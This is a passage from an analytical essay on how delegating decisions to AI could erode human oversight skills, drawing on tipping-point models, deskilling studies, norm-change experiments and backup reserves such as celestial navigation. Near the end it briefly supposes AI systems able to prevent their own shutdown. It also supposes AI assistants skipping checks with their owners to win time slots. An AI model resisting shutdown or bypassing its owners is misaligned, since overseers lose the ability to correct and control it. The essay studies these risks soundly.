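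A government could instead pay for training that doesn't depend on how many officers are at work, perhaps with teachers from abroad. If this added 2% of full capacity each year, capacity in the tipping model would rise from zero past 20% in about 13 years, after which ordinary training could take over. A program that added less than about 0.7% a year would stall before capacity reached 10%. So the collapse could be reversed, but somebody would have to pay for years of training in a skill that few employers are asking for. Any skills that restrainers had preserved would make the training cheaper.

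### Where published models find a threshold

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) derive a threshold from people's choices about how much to learn. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the case at hand. A loan officer, for example, needs to understand how businesses fail and also understand the particular borrower. Studying a case teaches her about both, but she gains only from understanding the borrower, while what she learns about business failure adds a tiny amount to what everyone knows. If an AI system gives her good advice about the borrower, she has less reason to study, so less is added to general knowledge, which also goes out of date as the world changes.

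Whether this leads to a collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the payoff from learning falls. Acemoglu and colleagues find a self-reinforcing collapse only if the elasticity of effort, ε, is above 4, so that a 1% fall in the payoff reduces effort by more than 4%. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X². The payoff from learning is proportional to the square root of X, so the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, chosen effort falls faster than needed effort as X shrinks, and the remaining knowledge disappears. The tipping model collapses for a similar reason, since at low capacity training shrinks with S² while losses shrink only with S.

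When effort is this elastic, a society that uses moderately accurate AI can keep a high level of knowledge if it starts above a tipping point. More accurate AI raises that tipping point, and beyond a critical accuracy, knowledge collapses wherever it starts. If effort is less elastic, better AI still reduces general knowledge, but smoothly.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose reversing a decline by suppressing AI recommendations until knowledge is safely above the tipping point, then permanently capping their accuracy. This works only if enough knowledge remains for people to rebuild it without AI. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it where training is mandatory. A compulsory examination for loan officers might therefore prevent a collapse even if it couldn't prevent a decline.

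Critics have questioned the assumptions behind the threshold. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends, and objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model never overlap, and argues that treating them more realistically would change the stability results.

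Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that generates knowledge without human effort. In that case, general knowledge never falls to zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. This is only partly reassuring for oversight, because an AI system that discovers why restaurants default adds to what is known about lending but doesn't train anyone to notice when its next discovery is wrong.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models apprenticeship and finds a mostly gradual loss. Beginners do routine work for an expert and acquire that expert's skill. If an expert's work consists of N units of routine tasks and machines do I of them, the expert takes on N − I beginners. Output in the long run grows each period by a factor of

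(N − I)^θ

where θ is larger when exceptional experts are more common. The best experts pass their skill to several people each, and those people displace weaker experts in the next generation.

With Ide's illustrative values, automating more entry-level work reduces the number of beginners per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by 68%, but its growth falls from 30% to 10% per period, and by the third period output is slightly lower than it would have been without the change. Every beginner still has a job, but growth slows because the best experts take on fewer beginners and the other beginners learn from someone less skilled.

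Growth in the number of experts slows smoothly as each expert trains fewer beginners, and stops when each trains only one on average. Below one, some beginners have nobody to learn from. If each expert trained an average of 0.8 beginners, and nobody could learn the skill any other way, each generation would have a fifth fewer experts than the last.

Ide also explains why the market may not prevent this. Beginners can't borrow against their future skills, because a lender couldn't repossess those skills, and wages can't go below zero. Beginners can therefore pay the best experts for training only with their labor, which automation makes less valuable. However, if automation also frees enough of an expert's time to run more projects, the expert may take on more beginners in total, and growth may rise. Automating tasks that teach beginners nothing doesn't harm training.

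Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, comes closest to modelling oversight itself. Capacity C is the ability of institutions to contest and change AI recommendations, and it evolves as

C(next year) = C × (1 − δD − α)

where D is the share of decisions delegated, and α applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so full delegation with no practice removes 17% of capacity a year. He estimates that capacity would pass a point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in anything from 8 to 50 years with other plausible values.

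This is weak evidence for a threshold. Sahoo assumes the point of no return, arguing that rebuilding would compete for money with well-optimized AI systems. His equation also has no term for training, so capacity can only fall or stay level, and with any steady delegation it must eventually pass whatever threshold he chooses. His proposals don't depend on the exact date, though. He wants protected budgets for institutions that prevent problems, and he wants people to keep making some important decisions themselves because the ability to deliberate fades without use.

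### Measured loss of skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study of 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced an AI detection system and in 22.4% afterwards. In his review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill. He treats this result as a signal rather than proof, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

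A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
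| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. The results don't rule out a modest loss, partly because three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary. AI can also help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied only six doctors in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, but found that those who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies.

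Aviation has a longer history of automation. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual control was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Reviewing an AI system's decisions is more like those mental tasks than like manual flying. But airline pilots have to pass regular checks, which most loan officers don't.

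All of these studies concern people who already had some skill. If a doctor's ability to spot adenomas returns after a few months without AI, a hospital can reverse the loss by switching the system off, but that can't restore a skill the doctor never learned. A society-wide collapse would require the supply of new practitioners to fail, and no study of working doctors or pilots can show that.

### Junior jobs

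Evidence on hiring, which Ide reviews, is more relevant because it concerns people who have yet to learn the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative decline in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Other results are mixed, including gains for younger workers in one study and little effect on earnings in Denmark.

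Evidence also suggests that early jobs matter for skill. Emanuel and colleagues used office closures and reopenings at a large American company to show that young engineers received more feedback when they sat near experienced coworkers, and later wrote better code. But nobody has yet tracked where the young workers displaced by AI end up, or whether they learn less there.

In the tipping model, the same fall in hiring can lower capacity slightly or make it collapse. Suppose 9% fewer junior posts reduce a from 1 to 0.91. If d is 0.16, capacity settles at 77% instead of 80%, but if d is 0.24, capacity collapses, and a fall of just over 4% would have been enough. So it is hard to judge the danger from a hiring figure without some idea of how close the occupation already is to the threshold.

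### Data that would reveal a threshold in time

Regulators could start by counting how many people qualify each year for every 100 working officers. In the smooth model, this number rises from 20 to 80 as capacity falls from 80% to 20%, because vacancies attract trainees. In the tipping model, it rises from 16 to 25 as capacity falls to half, then drops back to 16. A profession would be in serious danger if its experts were becoming scarcer and each remaining expert were training fewer people. Because this sign appears only after half the capacity has gone, regulators would benefit from watching the countries and professions that delegated first.

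Slower recovery gives an earlier warning. Suppose banks freeze hiring for a few months and then resume. In the tipping model, recovering half of a small shortfall takes about 17 months when d is 0.16 and nearly six years when d is 0.24. In the smooth model, it takes less than a year in both cases. If recovery took longer after each temporary disruption, that would suggest a threshold was near, even if the number of officers still looked adequate.

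These counts are useful only if the people counted can do the work. Every year, regulators could have a random sample of officers review a set of applications without AI, including some with serious errors. Sahoo suggests tracking how often people challenge AI recommendations, but this is hard to interpret on its own, since challenges would become rarer if officers lost skill but also if the recommendations improved. The unassisted test would help distinguish between these explanations. If officers challenged the AI less but did as well as ever on the test, their skill would be intact.

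Researchers could also measure the elasticity in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. They could give trainee officers AI advice of randomly varied accuracy, pay them for good decisions, and record how many hours they study. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in what an extra hour of study earns would cut study time by about a third. A much smaller cut would suggest a gradual decline among those trainees, and a larger one would be a reason to protect training before the number of officers began to fall.

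## Whether the habits of millions of users can tip

Most people practise their judgment in smaller ways than a loan officer does at work, such as by writing their own essays or deciding for themselves whether to take a job. Many now ask AI to help with these things or to do them entirely. No regulator could watch all of these choices, and there are far too many users to negotiate an agreement. Their habits might still change through *norm tipping*, in which common behavior changes rapidly once a committed minority passes a critical size.

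### How one person can stop a cascade

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must do something before that person joins in. He imagines 100 people in a square who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 riot. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, nobody joins the first rioter.

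The same could happen among 100 students who would each give up AI-written essays if enough classmates did. Even if two such classes had almost identical opinions, all 100 students could abstain in the first and only one in the second.

If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and a share r has joined so far, the share in the next period is F(r). The spread stops where F(r) = r. A survey of people's average willingness therefore can't predict the outcome.

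One person matters this much only if people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes join early or hold back by chance. At one level of this randomness, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees a single rioter joins 45% of the time, so the gap in Granovetter's crowd seldom stops the riot for long. They find that a little randomness makes outcomes more predictable, especially in large groups. Among millions of AI users, one person's threshold is therefore unlikely to matter, though a cascade could still stall if too few people had low thresholds.

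### When people want to match one another

Tipping works most easily for coordination norms, where people want to do what others do, such as driving on the same side of the road. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested tipping in a norm of this kind with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired people at random, showed each pair a face and paid them if they both gave it the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different name.

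In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five where they made up 25 to 31%, most of the others adopted it. One extra confederate made the difference in one pair of groups. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a universal figure. Their subjects' only reason to prefer the old name was also that others used it, whereas a student who stops using AI loses free time as well.

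A norm can survive when nearly everyone wants to drop it. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, had 1,020 people choose between blue and green in 54 small societies, most with 20 members. Blue paid better at first, but preferences shifted one person at a time until almost everyone would have earned more if the whole society had switched to green. Anyone whose choice differed from a randomly assigned partner's paid a penalty, which was larger when more people had chosen the partner's color.

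Suppose that a share q has moved to green, that green is worth b more than blue, and that the penalty rises in proportion to the share on the other side, up to p. A person who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q), for an expected cost of p(1 − q)². Choosing blue has an expected cost of pq². Green is better when b exceeds the difference, p(1 − 2q), which means

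q > ½ − b/(2p)

This matches the tipping threshold that Andreoni and colleagues derive. Their model predicts that societies will almost always change when the threshold is below 35% and seldom when it is much higher, because too few people are willing to go first. Their summary, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, gives these results:

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
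|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Members set the penalties themselves | Varied | 1 of 6 |
| Green worth more, or a smaller penalty | 30% or 23% | 11 of 12 |
| Members learn what others prefer, or hold a poll | 43% | 10 of 12 |

In the baseline societies, no more than 20% ever chose green. When members could set the penalties, even people who wanted change set them high, to avoid the losses from a failed attempt. The polls are more encouraging because they worked without changing anyone's payoffs. Students who privately disliked relying on AI might likewise change together once they learned how many classmates agreed, provided they had kept using it to match their classmates.

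### Conventions among AI agents

Populations of AI agents can also tip from one convention to another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired language-model agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same letter. Groups of up to 200 settled on a common choice without central direction. The committed group needed to overturn that choice ranged from 2% of the population (one agent out of 48) to a 67% majority. In one model's populations, the agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

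The size needed depended on the model and on which letter was already established, because repeated play favored some letters even when a single agent had no preference. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) finds similar differences in newer experiments and shows that a group can sometimes reach a convention more easily by adopting an intermediate one first. Critics have argued that such results can't be distinguished from models repeating their training data. The original team disputes this in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025).

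If AI personal assistants begin to make arrangements with one another, a few committed agents might change how meeting requests are formatted. They would have more trouble establishing a convention that assistants check with their owners before accepting, because an assistant that skips the check gets the better time slot.

### When abstaining still costs something

A student who uses AI after everyone else has given it up still saves time, and gets a better grade if the teacher marks on a curve. This is a dilemma like the banks', and no number of abstainers would change a purely selfish student's choice. But Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021) point out in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* that many people are conditional cooperators, who will bear a cost if enough others do. For them, a dilemma can become a coordination game.

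Suppose two students play the earlier game with two banks, so that using AI gains a student 3 and costs each of them 2.5. If only one uses it, that student finishes at 0.5 and the other at −2.5, a gap of 3. Suppose also that each dislikes inequality in either direction, as if it cost half the gap:

| | Other abstains | Other uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −4 |
| Use AI | −1 | −2 |

Each now wants to do what the other does, and abstains if the other is more than two-thirds likely to abstain. If they didn't mind being behind, anything above one third would be enough. Berger and colleagues conclude that the same campaign could tip one population, barely affect another and produce a backlash in a third, depending on people's preferences and on how much they lose by adopting the new behavior. A campaign against using AI for birthday messages is therefore more likely to work than one against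 using it for a thesis.

An experiment in Honduran villages suggests that more than a quarter of a group may need to cooperate at the start for cooperation to last in a dilemma. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), 2,591 people contributed to shared funds in groups of five for ten rounds. Groups soon separated into high and low contributors and rarely converged afterwards. Groups in which about 60% of members (three out of five) began by giving more than the norm were very likely to finish high. The researchers didn't plant these early givers, so they may have been a sign of a cooperative group rather than the cause of one.

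Persuasion could lower the number of people needed to tip a group. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) models a network in which 15 well-connected people who never waver bring everyone to cooperate in a dilemma, because they change what others think is right. The result depends on the model's assumption about how strongly opinions affect behavior.

People can sometimes choose which game they play. *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) compares a prisoner's dilemma with a tipping game, in which everyone wants to contribute once enough others do. The tipping game may rule out the best possible outcome, but it has a good outcome that can last. A class might do something similar by writing first drafts together in the library and allowing AI for later revisions. The class would give up full abstention from AI, but students would want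 to keep the habit as long as their friends came.

### A product that users would pay to remove

Social media shows how people can keep using something they wish didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, who had a real chance of receiving the offers they accepted. These are the average values the students put on four weeks without each platform:

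| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users need if other participants are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for all participants on campus to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with non-users included | $43 | $9 |

This resembles the ten-bank game, in which a bank would have to be paid 2.5 to show restraint alone but would pay up to 2 for all ten to show it. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wanted the platforms gone why they stayed, and the most common answer was fear of missing out. They found no such trap for a maps app, which only 5% of students wanted to do without.

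The payments also suggest that this trap won't tip by itself. About 10% of users put no positive value on their account when nobody else was leaving, and about 30% when others had been asked to leave too. Most would still have stayed, though the students may have expected few others to agree. The size of the trap is somewhat uncertain, since 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform's existence but only 33% said directly that they would prefer a world without it.

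If people use AI more while worrying about it, they could be in a similar trap, or they may like their own AI tools and worry about what companies and governments do with theirs. Researchers could test which is true by asking students how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a term while others kept using it, and how much they would pay for the whole university to give it up.

### Stigma that hides AI use

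In schoolwork, disapproval seems to make students hide their AI use more than it makes them stop. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) describes 19 computing students, most of whom hid their use from classmates and teachers by closing tabs or dimming their screens. They felt guilty about hiding it but kept doing it. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) finds that stigma and uncertainty make students more anxious about how others will judge them, and its interviews suggest that many respond by choosing carefully what to reveal.

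Concealment makes it harder for a group to tip toward abstaining. Suppose using AI saves a student 3 units of effort, and classmates' disapproval is as bad as losing up to 10 units, in proportion to the share who abstain. If everyone can see who uses AI, abstaining is the better choice once more than 30% of the class abstains. If users have a 50% chance of being found out, the threshold rises to 60%. At 25%, using AI is the better choice even if everyone else abstains. A public pledge has the same weakness, because a student can sign it and still use AI at home.

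Disapproval also fades as use becomes normal. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to judge short pieces of code, some labeled as written with AI. The label had no detectable effect on their ratings of the code or its author, or on whether they would recommend the author for a job. Nearly all the engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves.

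An earlier study by Gai and colleagues, which Butler's team discusses, did find a penalty for using AI at a Chinese technology company where 41% of engineers had adopted it. Reviewers who hadn't adopted AI rated AI users' competence 0.46 standard deviations lower, while the gap was 0.02 among reviewers who had adopted it. With those figures, the average penalty would be about 0.28 at 41% adoption and 0.03 at 97.8%. Job applicants who avoid AI to make a good impression would therefore gain less each year, while competing with people who can send many more applications.

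This evidence has limits. Some of the Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the label. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclose AI use lose trust, even among evaluators who like technology. The Microsoft label also described a person who had used AI as a tool. But in an older study by Huang and colleagues, engineers more often rejected code they believed a machine had written alone, so disapproval of full delegation may last longer.

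Norms for everyday writing vary with the audience. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), some respondents would tell colleagues, but not clients, about their AI use, and one tended not to mention using it for emails. A lecturer kept quiet about a failed AI experiment because colleagues were enthusiastic about AI. People can therefore hide their doubts about AI as well as their use of it, and one office could tip toward using it while a neighboring office tips away.

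Personal decisions are the hardest to influence through social pressure, because nobody sees whether someone asked an AI model about leaving a job or a marriage. But the person who takes bad advice bears much of the harm, which gives them a better reason for caution than a student or a bank has.

### A personal AI representative for everyone

If millions of people can't coordinate, software might do it for them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that advocate faithfully for individuals and can keep up with the competition that is displacing people. These delegates could read every contract, compare their owners' wishes and negotiate with one another in seconds.

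A faithful representative has the same incentives as its owner. If a million people played the basic banking game, each would bear only a millionth of the harm from their own choice, so their representatives would recommend delegating. The representatives could instead sign a pledge that takes effect only once more than 600,000 have joined, which is enough for the signers to gain. But each owner would do better still if the others signed and theirs didn't. The simulated users in Willis and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem, and in large groups most of them ended up with selfish programs.

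Companies and governments would also have representatives, probably more capable ones, since they can pay for more computing power. A company's agents can work toward one goal, while personal agents serve many owners who want different things. A government could reduce this inequality by giving every citizen an equally capable representative and having the representatives debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. That might help people agree on a limit, but the government would still have to enforce it. Owners who let their representatives decide everything would also lose practice in making decisions, which is part of the harm they were trying to prevent.

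### A field test in writing classes

Researchers could test for tipping in 250 university writing classes of 30 students each. In each class, they would pay a randomly chosen 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the students to write every draft without AI and to say so openly. With everyone's consent, a text editor that records typing and pasting would show what the other students did, because students may hide their AI use in a questionnaire. The classes would stay together for a second term without payments.

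Different explanations predict different results. The percentages below are invented, and show how many of the unpaid students write their own drafts by the end of the first term:

| Explanation | 0% paid | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping | 10% | 11% | 13% | 70% | 75% | Stays high where it rose |
| Ordinary peer influence | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | Drifts back |
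| Fashion | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | Moves together in all classes |
| A university rule | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Lasts while the university enforces the rule |

Real classes would tip at different points, so the averages might rise smoothly even if every class changed suddenly. The researchers should also check whether most classes end up either low or high. They would need to compare classes within the same university, because a university that bans AI drafts may already have had more reluctant users. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that new rules often result from changing attitudes.

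Instructors could grade half the classes at each payment level on a curve and the other half against a fixed standard. If only the fixed-standard classes tipped, universities would have to stop grading on a curve before a committed minority could change the habit.

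## What a restraining minority is worth after losing the race

Suppose restraint does not catch on, and most firms and people hand nearly all their decisions to AI. A few banks still employ loan officers, but these banks have lost most of their customers and prevented little of the harm. They might still be useful, because their officers could take over some of the lending if a fault forced the other banks to switch off their loan models. Until then, the officers could compare the models' decisions with their own, train newcomers, and show legislators that a bank can still operate with human loan officers.

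### What the insurance is worth

A reserve of this kind is worth its cost if

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance of a serious failure in a given year, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the reserve could prevent, and C is the yearly cost of the reserve.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a fault that puts the banks' loan models out of use for months, which would cost the economy $10 billion. Three of the ten banks keep their officers, at an extra cost of $8 million a year per bank, and together they could prevent 15% of the loss. Keeping the officers saves an average of $30 million a year and costs $24 million. If they could prevent less than 12% of the loss, keeping them would cost more than it saved.

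A bank knows what its officers cost, but nobody knows how often such failures will happen. It is also easy to overestimate r, because a reserve can look ready for years without anyone relying on it. Experience in other fields that have kept manual skills as a backup gives some idea of r.

### Navigating without GPS

The US Navy let one such skill lapse and then revived it. In 2006 the Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation, which fixes a ship's position from the sun, moon, planets and stars. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the academy resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam GPS or attack the ship's computers. The new teaching took up three hours of an existing course.

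A crew needs far more practice than that to cross an ocean. In February 2022, the USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California with electronic navigation switched off on the bridge. O'Donnell and Chlaupek (2025), who directed the voyage, describe it in *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation*. The ship drifted five miles off its track on the first day, stayed within two miles after that, and arrived on time. But the crew had practised on two earlier ocean crossings, and O'Donnell and Chlaupek each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge. Clouds twice kept them from fixing the ship's position for more than 15 hours.

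The backup is also less accurate. A skilled navigator can find a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles, compared with a few feet for GPS, according to Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015). That is good enough in mid-ocean but not in a narrow channel.

A rule has required Navy ships to practise celestial navigation daily since 2015. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on the Navy's course for navigators whether they had ever completed the daily exercise, and fewer than half said they had. Most admitted that it was the first thing they dropped when paperwork piled up. If a bank kept officers only for emergencies, their practice would probably lapse too.

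The Navy has since lengthened that course from five weeks to seven, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. O'Donnell says in the article that people who learn the manual methods first can notice when something is wrong on an electronic display. This benefit doesn't depend on a total failure, so the insurance calculation leaves it out.

The Navy also had a minority to learn from, because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped requiring celestial navigation. In gCaptain's *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants*, an officer recounts that he felt too rusty to teach the subject. When four of the academy's cadets joined the destroyer Benfold, he asked them to work with the crew on a passage from Japan to Guam without GPS.

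All of this suggests a neglected skill can recover within a few years if somebody still has it. But these were drills. On the Essex, nobody was jamming signals or shooting at the ship, and sailors in another room were following it by GPS, ready to step in if it strayed ten miles.

### Paper charts and cash

In May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's public health service, and the service shut down all its systems in response. Hospitals canceled many appointments and used their backup, paper records, to continue urgent care. Restoring the systems took about four months.

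McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied similar attacks on American hospitals using records from Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. The hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients in the first week. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, the death rate rose from about 3% to about 4%. Hospitals working on paper therefore kept most of their capacity but didn't keep patients as safe as before.

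Those hospitals had lost quick access to information, but they still had the doctors and nurses who knew how to treat patients. A bank that had dismissed its loan officers would also have lost their judgment, so its r would probably be lower than a hospital's.

Sweden is trying to preserve cash, which its people now rarely use. Since 2021, a law has required the largest banks to provide cash services across the country, and the government advises households to keep some cash for emergencies. The banks pay much of the cost. But shops could still refuse cash, and in 2024 an official inquiry recommended requiring sellers of some essential goods to accept it.

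A reserve can also fail because of something outside it. In July 2021, an attack on a software supplier stopped the tills at the supermarket chain Coop, which closed hundreds of Swedish stores. Even customers with cash couldn't buy anything. Some stores reopened by letting people pay through a phone app. The card networks were still running, so this wasn't a full test of cash as a reserve. Similarly, loan officers who could judge every application would be of little use if the bank's payment system needed the model's approval code.

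### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A bank that dismissed its officers to save money but kept their manuals would preserve only what the officers had managed to write down. It would lose their *tacit knowledge*, the part of a skill that people can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. People pass on this knowledge mainly by working together.

For a 1995 study reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American nuclear weapons laboratories. The laboratories had enormous computer programs for predicting explosions, but designers still relied on judgment to decide when to trust the predictions. One designer tried to write a textbook containing everything he knew and gave up. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the country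 had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958. As some experienced staff left, their colleagues, particularly the younger ones, came to trust the computer programs more. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how aging affected their weapons. Some of the designers opposed a test ban, so they had reason to stress how much they depended on tests. But their account fits what happened in the Soviet Union, which had a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by Mackenzie and Spinardi, points out that copying the bomb still took four years, slightly longer than inventing it had taken, although much of that effort went into producing plutonium.

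The American program later lost some knowledge of its own. In the 2000s, engineers refurbishing a warhead couldn't correctly make a classified material called Fogbank, which the country had stopped producing years earlier. The old process had depended on an impurity that the modern one removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have documented its importance.

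Preserving such knowledge takes a steady supply of trainees. An article reposted by LASG, a disarmament group in New Mexico, describes how the Los Alamos laboratory brought back a retired designer, then 67, to teach in a three-year course. The course admitted a dozen people every two years, so replacing fifty designers would take more than eight years.

### When AI strategies stop changing

A minority that does things differently might also be useful when nothing has visibly failed. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) models a market in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its strategy. Each agent has an enormous but finite list of strategies. It predicts the profit from each, picks the one it expects to earn the most, and learns from the result. It gets no feedback on strategies it doesn't try.

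Eventually, the agents predict the results of their own choices almost perfectly and stop trying new ones. They may still be wrong about the choices they don't make. In one example, two firms can each produce a low, medium or high quantity. If both choose low, each earns 1,013. A firm that switched to medium while its rival stayed at low would earn 1,125, but its agent starts out expecting only 778, so it never tries medium. Both firms keep producing the low quantity, and their customers pay a high price indefinitely.

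Banks could get stuck in the same way. If every bank's loan model rejects new restaurants, no bank learns which ones would have repaid. A bank whose officers lend to a few would learn whether those few repay.

In the model, a human manager can restart the learning by adding a strategy that wasn't on the agent's list. Neshenko and Ryall work out when a manager would pay to look for one:

η × δ^d × (2ω − 1) × s/(1 − δ) > K + η × (1 − δ^d) × V

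Here η is the chance that the search succeeds, s is the yearly saving it would bring, and δ is today's value of a dollar received next year. The market takes d years to settle afterwards. The firm then keeps the saving with probability ω, and otherwise loses the same amount to fiercer competition. K is the cost of the search and the disruption, and V is the value of carrying on as before.

If η is 0.5, δ is 0.9, d is 2, ω is 0.8, s is $10 million and K is $5 million, the left side is about $24 million. If the present strategy is worth $100 million, the right side is $14.5 million and the manager searches. If it is worth $300 million, the right side is $33.5 million and she doesn't search. Managers therefore have less reason to disturb the AI agents when the agents are doing better for the firm.

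A bank that has already lost most of its customers has a small V, so it has less to lose by experimenting. But it probably also pays more to borrow, which lowers δ and makes a distant gain less attractive.

The model assumes that people can sense what is missing from the list and that AI agents can't. Neshenko and Ryall accept that this advantage may be temporary, and they support the assumption largely with research from 2024 and earlier, when AI systems were much weaker. In the same journal, *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, 2026) argues that AI can do strategy if people make strategies verifiable. The restaurant example doesn't need the assumption, since a bank with an unusual AI model could make the same discovery, so variety is useful against lock-in whether or not it comes from people.

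### Why the reserve might not work

The three banks' loan officers may be too few to replace the models. Suppose they normally handle 10% of the country's business loans and can double that with overtime. If the models are out of use for two months, the officers could handle only about 20% of loans, although they could do more good by taking the most urgent applications first. In a longer failure, they could also train new officers. If each officer, including the new ones, trained two others every six months, the share of loans they could handle would grow from 10% to 90% in a year. Training might then be more valuable than the loans the original officers handled themselves, provided they had time to do both.

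Their skills may also go out of date. The stars that a navigator uses are almost where they were in 2006, but lending practices change. After ten years, borrowers might be using AI to prepare their accounts, and banks might be offering loans too complicated for anyone to price by hand. Officers who had handled only old-fashioned loans for loyal customers would have skills that few people needed. To stay useful, they would have to keep working on current cases, which costs more than keeping them on an on-call list.

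Competition could also remove the reserve before the failure happens. If the restraining banks have a 10% chance of closing each year, they have only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. This matters most if the danger grows as banks come to depend on their models, because the reserve would then probably disappear just as it became valuable.

The hardest objection is that AI may become so much better than people that nobody would want the officers back. If a model makes half as many bad loans as an officer, a bank whose model fails would do better to switch to another company's model than to a person. A second model would also be cheaper. The human reserve should therefore be valued only for failures that rule out the other models too, such as an attack on software they share or a discovery that none of them can be trusted. If a second model could cover half the failures in the insurance example,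 p would fall from 2% to 1%. The human reserve would then save $15 million a year and still cost $24 million.

People may still want a reserve for reasons the calculation leaves out, such as being able to reject what AI systems recommend. But this requires people to have enough control to switch the systems off. If the systems could prevent a shutdown, a reserve of a few hundred loan officers would have no decisions to take over.

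### Who would pay for it

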